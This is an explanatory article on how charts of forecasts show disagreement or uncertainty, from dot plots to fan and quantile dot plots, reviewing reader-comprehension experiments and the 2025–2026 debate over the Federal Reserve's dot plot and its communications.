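A chart can make disagreement look like uncertainty, or the reverse, even when the publisher has calculated both correctly. Dots represent people on some charts and shares of probability on others. A shaded band may show the middle half of a panel's answers or the range where the outcome will probably fall.

### What each mark stands for

| Format | What a mark stands for | What it shows |
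|---|---|---|
| Dot plot | A dot is one person's forecast | Disagreement |
| Histogram | A bar's height is the number of people whose forecasts fall in an interval | Disagreement, in less detail |
| Line chart | A thin line joins one person's forecasts for successive dates | Disagreement, and the change each person expects |
| Band around a median | The band holds a stated share of the forecasts, often the middle half | Disagreement, without outliers or camps |
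| Fan chart | Each shaded band has a stated chance of containing the outcome | Uncertainty |
| Quantile dot plot | A dot is an equal share of probability, such as 5 percent | Uncertainty |

A histogram's shape depends on where its intervals start. If a publisher groups the 18 Fed dots of June 2026 into half-point intervals starting at 3.25 percent, the bars hold 9, 8 and 1 participants, and the panel looks evenly split. If the intervals start at 3.00 percent, the bars hold 1, 11 and 6, and most of the panel seems to agree. Histograms suit surveys of hundreds of people, where separate dots would overlap, but a panel of 20 doesn't need one.

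Line charts let readers follow each forecaster from year to year, which is not possible with the Fed's unlinked dots. But when five people forecast the same path, their lines overlap and look like one, whereas five dots at the same value can be placed side by side.

A fan chart needs probabilities, which can come from the forecasters' own distributions or from the size of past errors. According to the review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), the simplest way to show a distribution over time is to draw lines connecting equal quantiles. For example, one line might join the values that inflation has a 5 percent chance of falling below each year, and another the values it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Shading the space between them gives a 90 percent band.

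To draw a quantile dot plot with 20 dots, the publisher cuts a distribution into 20 slices of equal probability, places a dot in the middle of each slice, and stacks dots that fall close together. Readers can then count dots instead of judging areas. If three of the 20 dots show inflation above 5 percent, the chance of that is about 15 percent.

### The same forecasts drawn twice

The seven economists worried about a blocked sea route all thought 3 percent inflation most likely but saw a 30 percent chance of 6 percent. Their forecasts produce these two charts:

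| | Dots at 3% | Dots at 6% | Each dot stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot plot of most likely outcomes | 7 | 0 | One economist |
| Quantile dot plot with ten dots | 7 | 3 | A 10 percent chance |

Both charts have the same column of seven dots at 3 percent. The panel has only seven economists, and none of them thinks 6 percent inflation is the most likely outcome, but a reader who mistook the quantile dot plot for a poll would conclude that three out of ten economists expected it. A reader who mistook the dot plot for a set of probabilities would rule out 6 percent, although every economist sees a 30 percent chance of it.

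The Fed's full committee would produce 19 dots, and researchers often draw quantile dot plots with 20, so readers couldn't tell the two charts apart by counting dots. Readers could also confuse different kinds of bands. A band holding the middle half of the economists' forecasts would shrink to a line at 3 percent, while a 90 percent fan would reach from 3 to 6.

### What readers take from a panel's dots

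In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested a dot plot much like the Fed's on 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. The experts, recruited through personal contacts, included central bank staff, financial journalists, people who work in financial markets and doctoral students in economics. Each person saw five invented inflation forecasts in different formats and could earn a bonus for correct answers. The dot plot showed nine experts' forecasts, and the text above it explained that each dot was the outcome one forecaster thought most likely.

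The table gives the results for the public. Ease is scored from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy), and perceived uncertainty from 1 (not at all uncertain) to 5 (extremely uncertain). The last column gives the share of people who correctly judged how likely inflation was to fall within a stated range.

| Format | Ease | Found the most likely value | Perceived uncertainty | Judged the probability correctly |
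|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 5.2 | 80% | 2.2 | No probability shown |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | 2.2 | No probability shown |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 2.7 | 50% |
| Single 99 percent range | 4.0 | 81% | 2.7 | 17% |
| Box plot | 3.9 | 74% | 2.6 | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 2.5 | 42% |

(A box plot draws a box around the middle half of the possible outcomes, with lines reaching out to the more extreme ones. The speedometer was a set of dials with a probability printed on each coloured zone.)

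Showing people nine forecasts instead of one did not make the future seem less certain to them. More than three-quarters of the public also gave a specific probability that inflation would be within the stated range, though neither the single line nor the dot plot shows a probability. Nearly all the experts recognised that they needed more information to answer, but some experts, too, took the dots as a sign of low uncertainty.

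A dot plot presumably looks more uncertain when the dots are farther apart, but McMahon and colleagues did not vary the spacing separately. Forecasts as split as the Fed's in June 2026 might have looked less certain to readers. Even so, a sentence explaining what each dot meant did not prevent the misreading.

Readers had little trouble finding the centre, and the differences between formats in the second column of results were not statistically significant. In *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions using Visualization*, Newburger, Correll and Elmqvist (2023) asked online participants to match bell curves to data in histograms, dot plots, box plots and strips of thin marks. Participants placed the centre fairly well and with little bias. Readers need more help with the spread than with the centre.

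### How many forecasters to draw

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups forecast the same figures, and newspapers and health agencies had to decide how many forecasts to show. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) counted 48 forecast charts that conveyed uncertainty. Of these, 29 used intervals and 14 compared several models or scenarios.

*Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in online experiments with 1,299 people in the United States, using real forecasts of American deaths. Each line on a chart came from a different research group. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 16 charts showing a 95 percent interval, a single median line, or between 2 and 15 separate forecasts. They rated how trustworthy each chart was from 0 to 100, and said whether deaths would rise, fall or stay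 the same over the next two weeks.

People trusted the interval most. They rated the median line 10 points lower and the chart with two forecasts 36 points lower. Drawing nine forecasts instead of two narrowed the gap with the interval to about 20 points, and drawing more than nine made no further difference.

The charts that people trusted most gave them the worst idea of what would happen. Weekly deaths fell by 32 percent over the two weeks, but people shown the interval or the median line were among the least likely to expect a fall. On a scale of −1 (a fall), 0 (no change) and 1 (a rise), the average answer was 0.68 lower for the chart with five forecasts than for the interval. Padilla and colleagues concluded that publishers face a trade-off between trust and accuracy, and that showing about six to nine forecasts balances the two.

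The trust ratings are better evidence than the predictions, because Padilla and colleagues judged accuracy against a single event, the fall in deaths in November 2021. Any chart that made people more hopeful would therefore have appeared to improve their predictions. In the second experiment, with 299 people, charts that included a best-case forecast led to better predictions than charts that included a worst-case one. If deaths had risen, the worst-case charts would probably have led to better predictions. The experiments show that people draw different conclusions from separate forecasts than from an interval, but they don't show that those conclusions are generally better.

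The researchers also asked people to count the lines. In the second experiment the lines were closer together, and 99 percent of those who saw charts without an added extreme forecast could count eight lines to within one. Only 73 percent could do so for ten lines, and 39 percent for twelve. Colour made counting slightly easier in the first experiment, but people rated the coloured charts 5 points less trustworthy than the grey ones. Thirty-five people said the lines differed because each covered a different state, although the label said the forecasts were for the whole country.

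Hurricane maps involve a similar choice, between one widening cone and a set of possible tracks. The cone widens because the storm's path becomes harder to predict, but readers can think the storm itself is growing. With separate tracks, a town under one line can seem to be in more danger than a neighbouring town between two lines. Padilla and colleagues based their sample size on Padilla's earlier experiment with hurricane charts, which had found a difference of 0.29 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

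A publisher can also combine some forecasts and leave others separate. *Striking a Balance*, first posted in 2024, compared five designs in two experiments, with 695 and 389 people. The designs ranged from a chart of every forecast to a purely statistical summary, and one of the three in between helped readers significantly.

### Dots that stand for probability

Most of the evidence for quantile dot plots comes from bus passengers. In *When(ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) devised the format for phone screens and asked 541 people, nine in ten of whom already used a bus-arrival app, questions such as how likely a bus was to arrive within ten minutes. Participants answered on a sliding scale. The variance of their estimates was about 1.15 times as high with smooth probability curves as with quantile dot plots, which means the dot plots reduced the typical scatter of the estimates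 by only about 7 percent.

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* warns that the best chart for understanding may not be the best for making decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested decisions by having 408 people choose when to leave for a bus, up to 40 times each. In one scenario, people earned coins for every minute they spent watching television at home or having brunch with friends, and lost coins for every minute they waited at the stop. After each decision they learned when the bus had come, and the coins counted towards their pay.

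By the end, people who saw a 50-dot plot made decisions worth 97 percent of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time (95 percent interval: 2 to 8 points). Their decisions were also more consistent. People who saw charts of the cumulative probability, which show the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, did nearly as well, while those who saw smooth curves or plain intervals did worse.

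A short written sentence giving the time after which the bus had a 60 or 99 percent chance of arriving worked nearly as well as dots, but one giving an 85 percent chance was hardly better than a single arrival time. A quantile dot plot lets readers choose the probability they need, whereas a publisher who prints one range has to guess it for them.

With practice, these passengers' decisions improved by about 5 percentage points over the 40 trials, but a reader of a quarterly forecast would need ten years to see 40 charts. The bus times also came from exactly the distribution on the screen, whereas a panel's distribution may be far too narrow.

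Readers who are new to a chart format also need it explained. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people were unfamiliar with quantile dot plots and found them fuzzier than smooth curves. In a second pilot, the researchers explained the format, and people rated the dot plots as more concrete than the curves.

### Why a range earns more trust than a disagreement

In Padilla and colleagues' first experiment, the separate forecasts covered a wider range than the interval, which might explain why people trusted them less. The second experiment used forecasts that spanned roughly the same range as the interval. When no extreme forecast was added, people still rated their trust in the separate lines 12 to 22 points lower than their trust in the interval.

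Clutter may explain part of the gap. *Vistrust* (2023), a large study of charts about COVID-19 and crop disease, found that complex charts can lower trust. But a chart with two lines has very little clutter, and in Padilla's first experiment people rated it 25 points below the chart with one line. Many were also unsure what the two-line chart predicted. With only two differing forecasts, readers can't tell which is the outlier.

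In their own explanations, about 14 percent of people said they trusted charts more when they showed more models, while 6 percent said they trusted them less. About a fifth said they had looked at how closely the forecasts agreed. One person thought that too many lines made it look as if the researchers all disagreed.

Trust in a range can be misplaced. Padilla and colleagues showed 800 people the same shaded interval with different labels:

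| Label on the interval | Average trust, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | 51 |
| 50 percent | 53 |
| 95 percent | 70 |
| 99 percent | 67 |

People noticed the label, but they trusted an interval that would usually miss about as much as they trusted one with an even chance of being right. A publisher should therefore not use a band in place of visible disagreement just because readers like bands. Hu, Endert and Xiong describe the wider research on trust as divided in *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations*. Some studies find that people trust simple displays more, while others find that showing uncertainty helps people place their trust more accurately.

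Putting a range and an individual forecast on the same chart can also confuse people. In Padilla's second experiment, 5 of the 99 people who saw only the interval were unsure what it implied about deaths. That rose to 24 of 100 when the researchers drew a best-case forecast over the interval, and 20 of 100 when they drew a worst-case forecast. An outlying dot over a fan chart might have the same effect, though these experiments didn't test that.

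### What happens after a forecast misses

All these trust ratings come from people who had not yet seen whether the forecast was right. In the second part of their study, McMahon and colleagues followed readers past that point, comparing a single line with a fan chart. (They describe the sample as 1,600 participants in one place and 1,600 observations in another. Each person went through the experiment twice, so there may have been only about 800 people.)

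Participants saw twelve years of inflation in an invented economy and forecast the next three. They could revise their forecasts after seeing the central bank's forecast, after learning the first year's actual inflation, and after the bank updated its forecast. Initially, 65 percent of participants had a final-year forecast within half a percentage point of the bank's. That share rose to 90 percent after they saw the bank's forecast, fell back to 65 percent after they learned that first-year inflation had missed it, and recovered to 84 percent after the update.

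At first, the inflation expectations of people who saw a fan chart were about 0.03 points further from the bank's forecast than those of people who saw a single line. Rholes, one of the researchers, had found a similar small advantage for single numbers in 2021 in work with Petersen. But when inflation came in far above the forecast and moved away from where the bank expected it to end up, the expectations of people who saw the fan chart stayed 0.25 points closer to the bank's forecast than those of people who saw the line. After the bank published its update, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

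Staying close to the bank's forecast made sense in this experiment because the researchers had made it the best possible one. With a real central bank, people might be right to stop following the forecast after a large miss. The researchers left dot plots out of this part, so the experiment can't show whether a dot plot would lessen the effect of such a miss.

Participants also had to give a range that would almost certainly contain inflation, yet between 65 and 75 percent of them gave one narrower than the middle half of past inflation rates. Seeing a fan chart with a 90 percent band also helped here, widening the average range by about a tenth of the width of that middle half. A 70 percent band barely changed the ranges, though it kept people close to the forecast after a miss about as well as the wider band did.

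### The Bank of Japan's circles and triangles

The Bank of Japan's outlook report charts each board member's forecasts for growth and inflation, with one mark for each variable in each year. The mark's height shows the outcome the member thinks most likely, as on the Fed's charts for those variables. Its shape shows how the member sees the risks. A circle means they are balanced, a triangle pointing up means they are tilted towards a higher figure, and a triangle pointing down means they are tilted towards a lower one.

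The economist mentioned earlier, who thought 2 percent inflation was most likely but feared that a war could push it to 10 percent, would appear as an upward triangle at 2. The triangle would show her worry about higher inflation, which an ordinary dot would not. The shapes also avoid a problem with the Bank of Korea's chart, where readers can mistake one member's three dots for three people.

The report also describes the board's overall view of the risks in words. MNI's *BOJ Sees Risks To Prices In FY25, FY26 Balanced* quotes an edition that described the risks to prices as "skewed to the upside" for fiscal 2024 and "generally balanced" after that. Readers can check this wording against the marks to see whether most of the board shares the view.

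The shapes show the direction of the risks but not their size. A member who expects inflation within 0.2 points of her forecast and one who would not be surprised by a miss of 2 points both get a circle if they think the risks are balanced. When the board raised its median forecast for fiscal 2026 core inflation from 1.9 to 2.8 percent, two members voted for a higher interest rate. According to Newsquawk, Takata explained his vote by saying that the risks to prices were already tilted upwards, and Tamura by saying that they were becoming significantly so. Both views would appear on the chart as the same upward triangle.

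No experiment described here tested whether readers understand the shapes. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people may decide more cautiously when a chart combines a numerical range with a verbal statement of confidence. This gives some reason to think a simple signal beside a number can affect readers, although the meaning of a triangle is less obvious than that of a sentence.

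### Rules for drawing the chart

| Part of the chart | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Axis | Keep the same scale from one release to the next, and make it long enough for the likely outcomes as well as the dots | Practice alone |
| Quantity on the axis | Choose between a running total and the change in each period before the forecasts come in | Experiments with COVID-19 charts |
| Meaning of a mark | Say on the chart what one mark stands for, and whether a band holds people or probability | Experiments, though labels did not stop every misreading |
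| Shape of a mark | Use dots for people and another shape, such as squares, for probability | Practice alone |
| Date | Print the dates when forecasters answered | Practice alone |
| Dots for people | Draw every forecaster in a panel of up to about 30 | Practice alone |
| Lines for people | Draw six to nine lines at full strength, and choose them by a rule fixed in advance | Experiments for the number, practice for the choice |
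| Dots for probability | Use 20 to 50 | Experiments with bus times |
| Colour | Use one shade of grey unless readers need to follow individuals | One experiment, for trust only |
| Fan chart | Include a 90 percent band | One experiment |
| Dots and fan together | Put them side by side on the same scale | Practice, with indirect support from the confusion over extreme forecasts |
| Median | Mark it with a thin line that does not cover the dots | Mostly practice |

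Padilla and colleagues cite studies in which people saw COVID-19 as riskier, or differed more in how risky they thought it was, when the axis showed deaths per week instead of a running total. A publisher that chose between totals and changes after seeing the forecasts could pick whichever made them look more dramatic.

The date matters because the Fed's dots can become stale between releases, as Engstrom found in *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (2026).

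There is little evidence on marking the median. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) predicted that marking the average would lead people to pay less attention to uncertainty. But in Fernandes and colleagues' pilots, people made similar decisions with or without the most likely arrival time on the display. Since most readers find the centre without help, a thick line or bright colour for the median adds little and may distract them from the spread.

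For the Fed's 2028 interest-rate dots, a label that follows these rules could read:

> Each dot shows the interest rate one participant thinks is appropriate for the end of 2028. The spread of the dots shows how far participants disagree, not how likely each rate is. Past forecasts this far ahead have typically missed by about 2.3 percentage points in either direction, more than the distance between the highest and lowest dots.

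## Whether to lead with the centre or the spread

At his June 2026 press conference, Kevin Warsh said the dots were evenly split between colleagues who wanted to hold or cut rates and those who thought a rise would be needed. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) also reported the split and gave medians only for growth, unemployment and inflation. Other outlets led with the median interest-rate forecast, which they rounded up to one rise. Both kinds of report described the same 18 dots, but readers would have expected a close argument over rates from the split and a rise from the median.

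Economists and officials disagree about what the Fed should put first. William English, who used to run its monetary affairs division, would build the release around the median. Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz would start from the individual views. Ben Bernanke wants a single staff forecast with alternative scenarios, and Warsh would rather the Fed said less.

### Explaining the median

In *Discussion of “Improving Fed Communication”*, English (2025) responded to Bernanke's proposal at a Fed conference in May 2025. He thought the Fed should improve its existing projections before adding another forecast. Participants would say more about their assumptions, and a short document would give the background to the median forecast and the reasons for it. It would also discuss the range, including why some participants want higher rates than others. English wanted the participants to approve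 the document, which he admitted might not be easy, but he thought it would help that the numbers were their own.

The median has the practical advantage of being a sensible first guess at what a committee will decide when it votes. If each member prefers rates closer to their own dot, any proposal above the median will lose to the median, because the person in the middle and everyone below will vote against the higher rate. A proposal below the median loses for the same reason. At the Fed the median is a rougher guess, because only 12 of the 19 participants vote, and the chair sets the agenda and tries to build a consensus.

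In English's document, the Fed would have trouble justifying the median forecast as a whole. The medians can come from different people, so the Fed might have to defend a combination that no participant had submitted. It could explain each median separately, but then readers would not learn how the figures fit together.

### Starting from the individual views

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz judge the Fed's publications by how much outsiders can learn from them about its reaction function. In their Money and Banking post of June 2026, they point out that a central bank can communicate less by disclosing more if the extra material is noise. By this standard the median is a weak place to start, since it doesn't show how any participant would respond to news. They would give readers the table that links each participant's rate path to their own economic forecasts.

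Even the current projections contain some of this information. In 2019, Money and Banking's *Dot-ology* used them to estimate a reaction function for the committee as a whole and concluded that the Fed should keep the dots and improve them.

The linked table would show how participants respond to small changes in the outlook, but it would show little about what they would do in a financial crisis or with interest rates already near zero. For those cases, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want the Fed to describe a few extreme scenarios and publish the spread of participants' responses. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, suggested something similar at a Bank of Korea conference in June 2025. According to American Banker's *Fed's Waller backs change to 'dot plot' economic outlook*, he said the Fed could easily give participants two scenarios and ask for their projections under each.

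Collecting dots this way would separate two things that an ordinary dot plot mixes together. In this invented example, five participants say what interest rate would be right if an oil route reopens and if it stays closed:

| Participant | Route reopens | Route stays closed | Which they think more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.375% | 3.875% | Reopens |
| B | 3.625% | 4.125% | Reopens |
| C | 3.625% | 4.125% | Reopens |
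| D | 3.625% | 4.375% | Stays closed |
| E | 3.875% | 4.375% | Stays closed |

On the Fed's present chart, each person would place one dot for the outcome they think more likely. The dots would span a full point, from 3.375 to 4.375 percent, but the range within either scenario is half a point, so much of the apparent disagreement about interest rates is disagreement about oil. The table also shows that everyone would set a higher rate if the route stayed closed, which the single dots would hide.

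Waller also suggested asking for projections six, 12 and 18 months ahead at every release, which would take almost no extra effort. Each column in the Fed's dot plot shows projections for the end of a calendar year, so the first column looks nine months ahead in March and about two weeks ahead in December. The spread in that column tends to shrink through the year even if participants' views of the economy are no closer. With fixed horizons, readers could compare the spread from one quarter to the next. Waller thought the Fed could not stop publishing projections, because people would conclude it was "hiding something".

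Bernanke doubts that the linked table would help most readers. It would contain about 20 numbers from each of 19 participants, and he expects only experts would follow it. Analysts might also spend their time guessing which row belonged to which participant and lose sight of what the committee as a whole was trying to do. If the Fed releases the table, he would make it a downloadable file, separate from the main publication.

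### One forecast with alternative scenarios

Bernanke agrees that the public should learn how the Fed would respond to events, but he thinks 19 separate projections are a poor base for explaining it. He proposes that the Fed's staff publish a report each quarter alongside the interest-rate decision. Its main item would be a single forecast for the economy and interest rates, with stated assumptions and consistent numbers. The staff could then work out alternatives to that baseline, such as a mild recession, and show what might happen to interest rates in each.

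He uses 2021 as an example. The Fed expected the rise in inflation to pass, and its communications relied heavily on that central forecast. It could have added what it would do if inflation turned out higher and more persistent, even without detailed figures. When inflation did persist, the public would then have had some notice of the Fed's response.

A dot cannot show a condition of this kind. It also looks like guidance about future rates even when the Fed wants to give none. Bernanke notes that policymakers contradict their chart, which shows interest rates for several years, when they insist that they decide meeting by meeting. Because the news media treat the median as a nearly official forecast, the Fed's credibility can suffer when events turn out differently, as they usually do.

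The Fed introduced the dots in January 2012 to show that policymakers expected low rates to last. It had kept rates close to zero for about three years, but investors kept expecting a rise soon, which pushed up the cost of borrowing. Bernanke would keep the projections, at least at first, because they are one of the few sources of figures on what policymakers themselves think, though he now thinks their faults could justify dropping them. He would also add dot plots for growth, unemployment and inflation to show the range of views on those too. In his slides for the May 2025 conference, he recommends putting less emphasis on the medians and more on uncertainty and alternative scenarios.

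Other central banks don't publish individual projections. The European Central Bank relies on a staff forecast. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios for American tariffs instead of a central forecast.

English called the proposed changes very risky. He expected a staff forecast published alongside the participants' projections to confuse the public if the two differed. A chair under pressure might then dismiss the new report as "only the staff view", which would defeat its purpose. He also doubted that scenarios written by staff would reveal much about the committee, because they would depend on the staff's estimate of how it behaves. He warned that publishing a crisis scenario when a financial crisis looked possible might help to set one off, and that a scenario about government policy could draw the Fed into political arguments. To avoid these dangers, the staff might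 keep to bland, uninformative scenarios.

Bernanke addresses some of these concerns. Investors pay close attention to the European Central Bank's staff forecast because the bank's policymakers keep referring to it. Fed participants already write down whether they agree with the Fed staff's forecast, so the Fed could publish a summary of those comments to explain any differences. He would also let the committee choose, on the first day of its meeting, which of three or four prepared scenarios to release, so that it could keep sensitive ones internal.

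The economists Bordo, Levin and Levy propose that the committee write the scenarios itself, using the process that now produces the individual projections. Policymakers would then be answerable for the scenarios. But English recalled that the committee found it very hard to describe its decisions under alternative scenarios when it tried in 2012.

Scenarios also need probabilities. If the Fed publishes a baseline and a recession scenario without them, readers can't tell whether the recession has a 5 percent or a 40 percent chance, and a business would prepare very differently for each. Collecting these probabilities from participants would again produce a spread of individual estimates.

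### Publishing less

Warsh told senators in April 2026 that he does not believe in *forward guidance*, official indications of where interest rates are heading. He argues that it ties policymakers to a path even after the economy has changed. He also thinks that too many officials make too many statements, which adds noise, and that the Fed's short-term forecasts are falsely precise.

In June he withheld his own dot but encouraged his colleagues to submit theirs. He said he objected to the projections "at least as it is currently structured". He set up a task force of Fed staff and outside experts to review the bank's communications, and said he would not be surprised to see a new framework by the end of the year. In *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, Hoffman (2026) thought he was probably right that the dot plot was more trouble than it was worth.

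The Fed published projections again in September, still without Warsh's. On 12 November, the Federal Reserve (2026) released a revised meeting schedule for 2027. 김 (2026), writing for the Korean news agency Newspim, reported that the committee will hold eight meetings but decide interest rates at only seven. It will spend the late October meeting on long-term strategy, without a vote or a policy statement. The year's last decision moves from December to 16–17 November, and the committee won't meet again until 25–26 January 2028. Warsh plans two strategy meetings and six rate decisions for 2028.

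The Fed's calendar marks a meeting with an asterisk if participants will submit projections for it. A March 2026 version of *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)* had asterisks beside four of that year's meetings, the last on 8–9 December. 김 reported that the new calendar no longer has asterisks beside the March, June and September meetings of 2027. That suggests the Fed may stop publishing the dots, but it has not announced this. The schedule is tentative, and the Fed may not want to promise projections before the review has decided their future.

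According to *Fed unter Warsh* (2026), a German investor site's summary of press reports, the review covers press conferences, projections, meeting formats, minutes and transcripts. As of 1 December 2026, the review had not reported. Traders thought a rate rise to 4.00–4.25 percent at the upcoming December meeting was almost certain.

*Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (Kelty, 2026) summarised a New York Times report in which several former officials worried about combining fewer meetings with less guidance. English told the newspaper that a committee that meets often doesn't need to say as much, because it will soon act again. "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter", he said. About ten weeks will separate the last decision of 2027 from the first of 2028. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, argued that markets can't adjust in advance to concerns the Fed keeps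 to itself. Current officials seem largely to support the new schedule, which gives them more data to consider before each vote.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz see a conflict within Warsh's case. Fewer speeches would help if the Fed's policy is sound and too many voices are drowning it out, but if the policy is incoherent, saying less would only hide the fault and make it harder for Congress to find. They also quote Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, who said of the dot plot that "you can't beat something with nothing".

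Warsh's argument also depends partly on how people treat the dots. Publishing them could do real damage if investors take them as promises or policymakers feel bound by them.

### Do markets read the dots as promises?

D'Amico, King and Torralba (2026), in *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?*, measured how far investors' expectations move when a new median surprises them. Before each release, the New York Fed asks market participants to predict the median dot. The researchers subtracted that prediction from the published median to get the surprise. They compared the surprise with the change in market expectations for the same date, which they took from contracts that pay out according to future overnight interest rates. Their data cover 43 releases from September 2015 to June 2026.

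If investors believed the median was a promise, a median 0.25 percentage points higher than expected would raise their own expectations by 0.25 points. In fact they rose by about 0.05 points on the day of the release. The table shows the percentage of the surprise that markets took on, over the whole day and in the 30 minutes around the release:

| Date of the projection | Whole day | 30 minutes |
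|---|---|---|
| End of the current year | 19% | 24% |
| End of the next year | 34% | 26% |
| End of the year after that | 20% | 13% |
| One year further ahead | 10%, not clearly different from zero | No data |
| All together | 22% | 20% |

The half-hour figures matter because the press conference and other news also affect prices that day. The two columns are close, so the dots probably caused most of the response.

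The survey measures traders' expectations imperfectly, and random errors in it would make the response look too small. But they could hardly make a full response look like one of about 20 percent, because by the usual formula for such errors, about four-fifths of the variation in the measured surprises would have to be noise.

D'Amico and colleagues conclude that investors see the dots as uncertain forecasts that depend on the economy. The figures would also fit investors who take the dots as sincere intentions but trust their own forecasts more. In either case, investors are not treating the dots as promises. This agrees with Bernanke's view that the public did not mistake the projections for an official plan, as some had feared early on, although the study covers only investors and not households.

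Investors seemed to learn mainly about policymakers' behaviour from the dots. Controlling for surprises in the growth and inflation projections reduced the response to the interest-rate surprise only slightly, from 23 to 20 percent. If investors had been using the dots only to learn about the Fed's economic outlook, the drop should have been much larger.

They also tested whether the response to the median was weaker when policymakers disagreed widely, as one might expect if readers took the spread into account. The width of the middle half of the dots made little difference. The median may be just as informative when the committee is divided, or traders may pay too little attention to the spread. The second explanation would fit English's observation that the uncertainty figures the Fed already publishes get surprisingly little notice, but the study can't distinguish between the two.

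Duke University's panel guessed 0.15 points too low for June 2026. If investors were as surprised, the estimates imply that their expectations would have risen by roughly 0.03 points at the average rate of response. The two-year government bond yield rose by 0.084 points that day. The yield is a different measure and also reflected the Fed's policy statement, but investors may also have reacted to the nine dots above the current range, which the median did not reveal.

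### How quickly expectations catch up

D'Amico and colleagues also estimated what happens in the quarters after a release, using a model in which the median dot and the market's expectation for the same date can each move towards the other. In their example, the median for two years ahead comes out 0.25 points higher than expected. The market's expectation is up by 0.05 points at first and by about 0.18 points after two quarters. The median rises a little further before falling back, and the actual interest rate ends up about 0.18 points higher than investors had expected before the release.

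On these estimates, the dots contained useful information and investors were slow to use it, but the estimates are imprecise. The 90 percent confidence interval around the actual rate is about 0.40 points wide by the end, so the lasting effect could be close to zero or larger than the original surprise.

Engstrom found that the Fed's interest rate projections had smaller errors at many horizons than the average private forecast, several measures based on market prices, and statistical models that forecast from recent economic data. This is a strong result given that participants don't offer their projections as forecasts.

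He also tested whether private forecasters hold on to the dots for too long. Suppose the September median for the end of next year is 4.0 percent, and news in October and November points to 4.6. A forecaster who used all the news would move to 4.6, and she would be as likely to be too high as too low. If she is still attached to the old median, she may move only to 4.4. That is 0.4 points above the old median, and the actual rate will on average be 0.2 points above her forecast. So if forecasters hold on to old dots, the gap between their current forecasts and the last median should predict their later errors.

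Engstrom found this effect in surveys of forecasters and, more weakly, in market prices. It persisted after he allowed for the state of the economy and the compensation investors demand for risk. He gives the example of December 2021, when the median projection was for a gradual rise in interest rates. By early 2022, inflation data and the Fed's statements pointed to a much faster rise, but private forecasts and market rates moved away from the December median only slowly.

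Forecasters tend to respond slowly to all kinds of news, with or without a dot plot. Engstrom found the link with old dots in addition to this general tendency, but he presents anchoring only as a possible explanation.

D'Amico and colleagues found that investors give new dots too little weight, while Engstrom found that forecasters give old dots too much. Slow updating could reconcile the two results, because someone still relying on September's dots will be late to adopt December's.

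Neither study supports abolishing the projections. Without them, private forecasters would lose information that has been more accurate than their own forecasts. The projections can go stale, which is a reason to update them more often, or to print a warning when important news has arrived since participants answered. It is also a reason to worry about holding fewer meetings, if the dots continue.

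### Do the dots bind policymakers?

In March 2026, none of the 19 participants thought the appropriate rate at the end of the year would be above the range at the time. Six months later, the committee raised the range. Participants were able to abandon their March dots when a war pushed up energy prices, even if they felt committed to them.

That is only one episode, and a large shock makes a change of mind easy to explain. A weaker version of Warsh's claim could still be true, that publishing forecasts makes policymakers slower to change their minds without preventing them from doing so. D'Amico and colleagues found some evidence of slow revision. When the median forecast for two years ahead moved in one quarter, it tended to move a little further in the same direction in the next. Reluctance to abandon a published number would produce this pattern, but so would caution unrelated to publication,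 or bad news that arrived gradually.

The 2021 inflation, when the Fed's projections lagged behind prices, is just as hard to interpret. Interest rates stayed near zero until March 2022, and in 2022 and 2023 the projections were too high instead. Warsh can argue that policymakers were slow to raise rates because they had published forecasts to defend, but a policymaker who believed the inflation would pass had no reason to raise them, even if her forecast had been private.

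Accuracy doesn't settle the question either. The dots might predict interest rates well because policymakers understand their own thinking, or because they feel obliged to do what they have forecast. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare private and published projections by the same people, and the Fed has no such comparison. If it stops publishing the dots but keeps collecting them, researchers could eventually check whether participants revise unpublished projections faster than published ones.

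### When experts rely on different models

Specialists who collect expert opinions on environmental and engineering risks have argued for decades over whether to combine those opinions. In *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996), David Keith warned that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is right. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014), Granger Morgan made a related case for carrying each view through the analysis separately, rather than averaging them at the start, when experts disagree because they hold different models of how something works.

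Whether a report leads with the centre or the spread of forecasts can affect decisions such as how high a town builds its sea wall. A low wall costs $100 million and a high one $300 million. If the sea rises by two metres, the low wall will fail, causing $500 million of damage. Of ten experts, five think the nearby ice sheets are stable and put the chance of such a rise at 5 percent. The other five think the ice is close to collapse and put the chance at 80 percent.

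| | Chance of a two-metre rise | Expected cost of the low wall | Cost of the high wall | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable ice | 5% | $125 million | $300 million | Low |
| Collapsing ice | 80% | $500 million | $300 million | High |
| Average of all ten | 42.5% | $312.5 million | $300 million | High |
| Average if one expert joins the stable-ice group | 35% | $275 million | $300 million | Low |

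If the council averages all ten forecasts, its decision depends on which scientists happened to be on the panel, and replacing one of them could change it. Keeping the views separate shows the council that its choice depends on whether the ice is stable, so it might pay for more research before building anything. Sometimes separate analysis also shows that the dispute doesn't affect the decision. If the high wall cost only $110 million, both groups would recommend it and nobody would need to combine their forecasts.

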